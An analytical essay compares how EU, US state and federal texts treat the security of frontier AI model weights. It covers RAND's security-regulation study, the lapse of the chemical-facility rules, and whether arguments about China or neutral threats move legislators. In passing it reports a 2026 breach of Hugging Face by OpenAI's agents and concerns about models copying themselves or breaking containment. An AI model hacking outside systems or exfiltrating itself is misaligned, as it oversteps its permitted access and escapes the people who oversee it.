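The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) asks agencies to help American developers protect their innovations from "malicious cyber actors, insider threats, and others." It names China elsewhere, such as in its discussion of Chinese models and influence in international bodies. The plan also calls for military and intelligence data centres that can resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors." This is close to what Nevo proposes, but the purpose is to protect the government's own data and systems. The plan's recommendations impose no duties on companies.

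The most recent defence authorisation act became law in December 2025. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) quotes its Section 1513, which orders the defence secretary to develop a framework of "cybersecurity and physical security standards and best practices" to reduce risks to the department from the AI it uses. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) notes that the department must weigh the costs of its requirements against their benefits. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the Pentagon must then write the framework into its contract rules and its certification programme for contractors. The framework would apply to companies that develop, store or host AI for the Pentagon, but not to developers with no defence contracts.

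The table compares how the five texts treat weight security.

| | Threats named | China named as the threat? | What it asks for | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Non-state attackers, insiders, models that copy themselves | No | A security goal and a long list of measures | The AI Act binds; the Code is voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Hacking, biological attacks, loss of control | No | A published description of the company's own practices | Yes |
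| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic risks; internal or external parties | No | Nearly the same as California | Yes, from January 2027 |
| US AI Action Plan | Hackers, insiders and others | Not in the passage on protecting developers | Help from federal agencies | No |
| FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513 | Risks to the Pentagon | Not in its stated purpose | Standards that the Pentagon has to write | Defence contractors, once the rules exist |

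### Whether neutral reasons lead to weaker duties

Policymakers might readily agree with a reason for securing weights that doesn't depend on who the thief is, but not feel strongly about it. If so, laws based on such reasons would cover many companies but require little of them. The state laws fit this pattern. They apply to every large frontier developer that meets their thresholds, whether or not it works for the government, but they largely let each developer decide how to secure its weights.

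The history of the EU Code may fit it too. METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, says in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) that an older version drew on the third draft of the Code. That older version called for security "meeting at least RAND SL3", so the Code's drafters probably considered requiring SL3 before letting each company define its own goal. Dropping it would not show that the reasons were too weak, since the drafters took comments from AI companies, which had an interest in flexibility, and RAND had not intended its levels as a compliance standard.

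These five texts can't settle the question, because none justifies a duty to protect weights mainly by reference to China. A fair test would compare them with a law that did. If Section 1513 turns out stricter than the state laws, that will probably be because a customer can set contract conditions that a state legislature would struggle to impose on a whole industry.

When Congress does name China, it often regulates dealings with Chinese companies. A summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig lists several sections of the same defence act that forbid purchases from, or certain dealings with, entities in China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. These bans are binding, but they don't make an American developer's servers harder to break into. The China argument has so far led more often to restrictions on China than to security requirements for American AI companies.

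### What terrorism and crime have justified elsewhere

Other industries give better evidence that neutral reasons can support strict rules. After a rise in bank robberies, Congress passed the Bank Protection Act of 1968, which told regulators to set minimum security standards for banks. In June 2002, after anthrax sent through the mail had killed five people the previous year, Congress tightened control of laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and required government screening of people with access to them. Years later, the FBI concluded that the sender was an American scientist at an army laboratory, whom Congress would have missed if it had required screening only for people with foreign ties.

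In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), RAND researchers Mitch, Malone and colleagues compared American security rules for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards and government contractors. They found that the bodies that created these rules generally believed market forces alone would not produce enough security.

They identify several reasons for acting, two of which apply easily to weights. In some industries, one careless company can harm all the others, as when a badly run utility destabilises the grid. A developer with poor security could similarly undo its competitors' precautions by losing a dangerous model. In other industries, an accident or attack would mostly hurt outsiders. More than 89 million Americans, for example, live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical facility. Nevo argues that an accident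 or attack at an AI company would also mostly hurt outsiders.

Nuclear power is the best example of neutral reasons leading to strict rules. A plant can't operate without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and operators have to defend it against armed attackers and insiders of any nationality. Since 1967, however, they have not had to design a plant specifically to withstand attack by "an enemy of the United States", which includes foreign governments, the most powerful attackers. Regulators left that defence to the armed forces.

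A similar division of labour for AI would make companies responsible for stopping gangs and insiders, and the government responsible for stopping hostile states. It would work less neatly than it does for power stations, which the air force can defend from outside, because defending weights against Chinese hackers means changing the company's own computers and buildings.

Health care has binding rules on data protection, but enforcement is thin. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires hospitals, insurers and others to protect patients' records. From 2010 to 2023 the number of government investigators fell by 30 percent, at one point to only 60, while complaints and breaches rose sharply. In 2024 an official review found that the government's audits were too narrow to show whether electronic records were safe.

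Mitch and colleagues propose four approaches to AI security and rate each one.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
| Security as a condition of selling AI to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
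| Voluntary cooperation with the government | Low | Low | Low |

Section 1513 resembles the second approach. Its weakness is that a company can avoid the rules by giving up government work, so an agency that wants many suppliers has a reason not to demand too much. The state laws are closer to the first approach in whom they cover, but they lack common standards for securing weights.

Only the first approach aims to protect weights against hostile states. This is a good argument for taking the political appeal of citing China seriously. Binding standards for that level of protection would need an act of Congress, and members would have to accept high costs for an industry many of them want to help. Mitch and colleagues think the choice of approach should depend mainly on how dangerous policymakers believe AI is. A legislator who expects a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear accident might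 support strict rules regardless of who might steal the weights.

The ratings are the researchers' judgements. They found too little public data to say which existing rules had produced the best security, and they interviewed relatively few current employees of AI companies.

### How the chemical-facility rules lapsed

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards show that fear of terrorism can persuade a legislature to impose security rules on an industry, but that those rules can be fragile. Congress first authorised the standards in 2006, because terrorists might steal chemicals for a bomb or attack a plant to release a toxic cloud. It renewed them in 2014 in an act with "Terrorist Attacks" in its title. High-risk facilities had to meet 18 standards. Each standard described a result, such as controlling who could enter, and let the facility decide how to achieve it.

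The programme's authority expired in July 2023. Mitch and colleagues (2025) report that the agency in charge could no longer enforce the rules. Facilities could then choose whether to keep their fences and guards.

Politicians still cared about terrorism. Three days before the deadline, the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but the bill did not pass the Senate in time because one senator, Rand Paul, objected to a quick vote. Too few senators treated the rules as urgent. It was 22 years after the attacks of September 2001, and if the programme had prevented a disaster, its supporters would have had no dramatic event to cite.

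The Department of Homeland Security had also not updated the programme's guidance on cybersecurity for chemical facilities in more than a decade, and some companies thought the standards no longer applied to them. Slow updates would be a bigger problem for AI, because a guide to protecting weights could be out of date within a year or two.

Weight-security rules justified by the threat of terrorism could lapse in the same way if no attack occurred. Rules justified by rivalry with China might last longer because the rivalry is unlikely to end, but they could weaken if relations improved. Permanent rules have no expiry date, but they still need staff. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole AI Act team to 200. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that governments currently struggle to provide the technical expertise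 needed to enforce such rules.

### The political reaction to the incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents tested whether a danger with no Chinese connection could move American officials. On July 22, *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported renewed calls for regulation. In September, Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). His interest suggests that concern about runaway AI is not confined to Democrats.

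Some government actions that followed the breach were not responses to it. On September 30, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the incident. A House Armed Services Committee plan to have the Pentagon collect reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities also predates July. These actions show that officials were already concerned about AI, but they aren't evidence that the breach changed anyone's mind.

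President Trump was unmoved at first. By mid-September he had rejected guardrails for AI and said the only one needed was a strong and smart president. On September 29, he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. He also promised that day never to "stifle" AI.

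The accord is some evidence that the incidents mattered, because it calls for companies to control their own systems, whereas a response to espionage would more likely have focused on keeping foreigners out. But Trump may have been responding to several AI executives who had been publicly urging caution that month. None of the reported terms sets a level of protection for weights. The accord is closest to voluntary cooperation in the RAND researchers' classification, and they expect that approach to achieve the least security.

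Trump has since started to set up a body for this work. Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026) reports that on October 4 he chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Putting an intelligence chief in charge could draw more attention to foreign spies, but it is too early to tell much about what the force will do. On October 5, the New York City Council heard warnings from current and recently departed employees of AI companies.

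Three months is a short time to judge the effect of an incident. The electricity industry set up a voluntary body to promote reliability after a blackout in 1965 left more than 30 million people without power. Some companies didn't fully follow its standards, and the body eventually asked Congress for the power to enforce them. Congress made the standards mandatory in 2005, two years after an even larger blackout. OpenAI likewise called in September for mandatory national rules on AI safety, although a company might also want national rules to replace stricter or conflicting state rules.

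The reaction is also better evidence about some arguments than about others. OpenAI has not reported that any weights left the company, and no gang or terrorist group was involved. The attack may make officials more willing to consider self-exfiltration, but it gives them no new reason to worry about ransomware gangs or biological terrorism.

### What China adds in Washington

People who cite China when arguing for securing model weights can point to unusual bipartisan agreement in Congress. In January 2023 the House voted 365 to 65 to create a select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, with most Democrats joining the Republicans. The committee's members and staff are responsible for hearing arguments about China. No House committee exists specifically to deal with insiders or terrorists who might steal an AI model.

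The argument from Chinese espionage also suits the defence budget, which Congress passes every year and is large enough to pay for expensive security. A proposal for data centres costing tens of billions of dollars is easier to defend as protection against a rival superpower than against extortion. GovWin's *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists a proposed partnership between the government and companies to protect highly capable AI systems. The partnership would come closer than Section 1513 to protecting frontier developers' weights, whoever their customers are. Its inclusion shows that a defence bill can cover weight security, but not that members proposed it because of China.

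But a politician can accept every premise of the China argument and still vote against a security law because America might lose its lead. Mitch and colleagues point out that strict requirements could slow American developers and help competitors in China that don't face them. The argument about insiders is less vulnerable to this objection, because limiting access to weights slows a company only a little. The same is true of the argument about gangs, as long as it is used to justify only SL3.

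The China argument can also narrow the questions that legislators ask. Senators Banks and Grassley wanted to know how many people with privileged access were Chinese nationals. An official worried about all insiders would care more about whether anyone with that access, including any Chinese spy, could copy the weights without a colleague's approval.

### What neutral reasons add abroad

The EU's rules apply to any developer that puts a model on the European market, so an American company and a Chinese one have the same duty to protect a model that meets the Act's threshold. Chinese espionage would be a poor reason to make a Chinese company guard its own weights, but the risk of theft by insiders and criminals applies to it just as well. Many Chinese developers would avoid much of this duty by publishing their models, since the Code stops requiring protection once the weights are public.

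The Code could influence companies outside Europe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the Code may show which practices will shape global expectations of frontier developers. A company that already keeps a register of its weights for European regulators has less reason to resist a similar American rule. But the Code's influence depends partly on whether companies think Europe will enforce the law behind it.

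Neutral reasons are also easier to raise with Beijing. Chinese officials can discuss criminals, biological weapons and escaped AI agents without first admitting to espionage, and they have their own reasons to fear all three. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a wider dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The agreement doesn't show that Chinese officials accept any duty to secure weights, and either side could use the talks mainly to learn about the other's capabilities.

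An advocate can talk about China to a defence committee and about insiders to officials in Brussels, and recommend the same SL3 controls to both. But each audience can hear what the other is told. A European government may be less willing to adopt a security standard if American officials describe it at home as a way to keep the United States ahead of everyone else.

### Whether anyone has tested the messages

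No one appears to have published an experiment comparing how legislators or their staff respond to different reasons for securing model weights. Claims that only the China argument works in Washington, or that concerns about terrorism work just as well, therefore rest on experience and on indirect evidence from laws and votes.

The closest evidence comes from a study of AI policy in general, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023). The political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 state legislators about AI, and legislators engaged about equally with emails that told a story and emails that gave expert information. If this holds for weight security, a vivid account of OpenAI's agents might attract as much interest as a table of RAND's security levels. But opening a link takes far less conviction than voting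 for a law, and the study did not compare arguments about different thieves.

Testing these arguments on Congress would be difficult because it has only 535 members. Suppose researchers sent a message about China to half of the members' offices and one about criminals to the other half, and 20 percent of offices replied to the less effective message. The experiment would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if about 31 percent replied to the better one. A smaller difference could easily be mistaken for chance, even if it would be enough to decide a close vote. Researchers could detect much smaller differences among the roughly 7,400 state legislators, but state legislators don't vote on the defence budget and may care less about China than members of Congress do.
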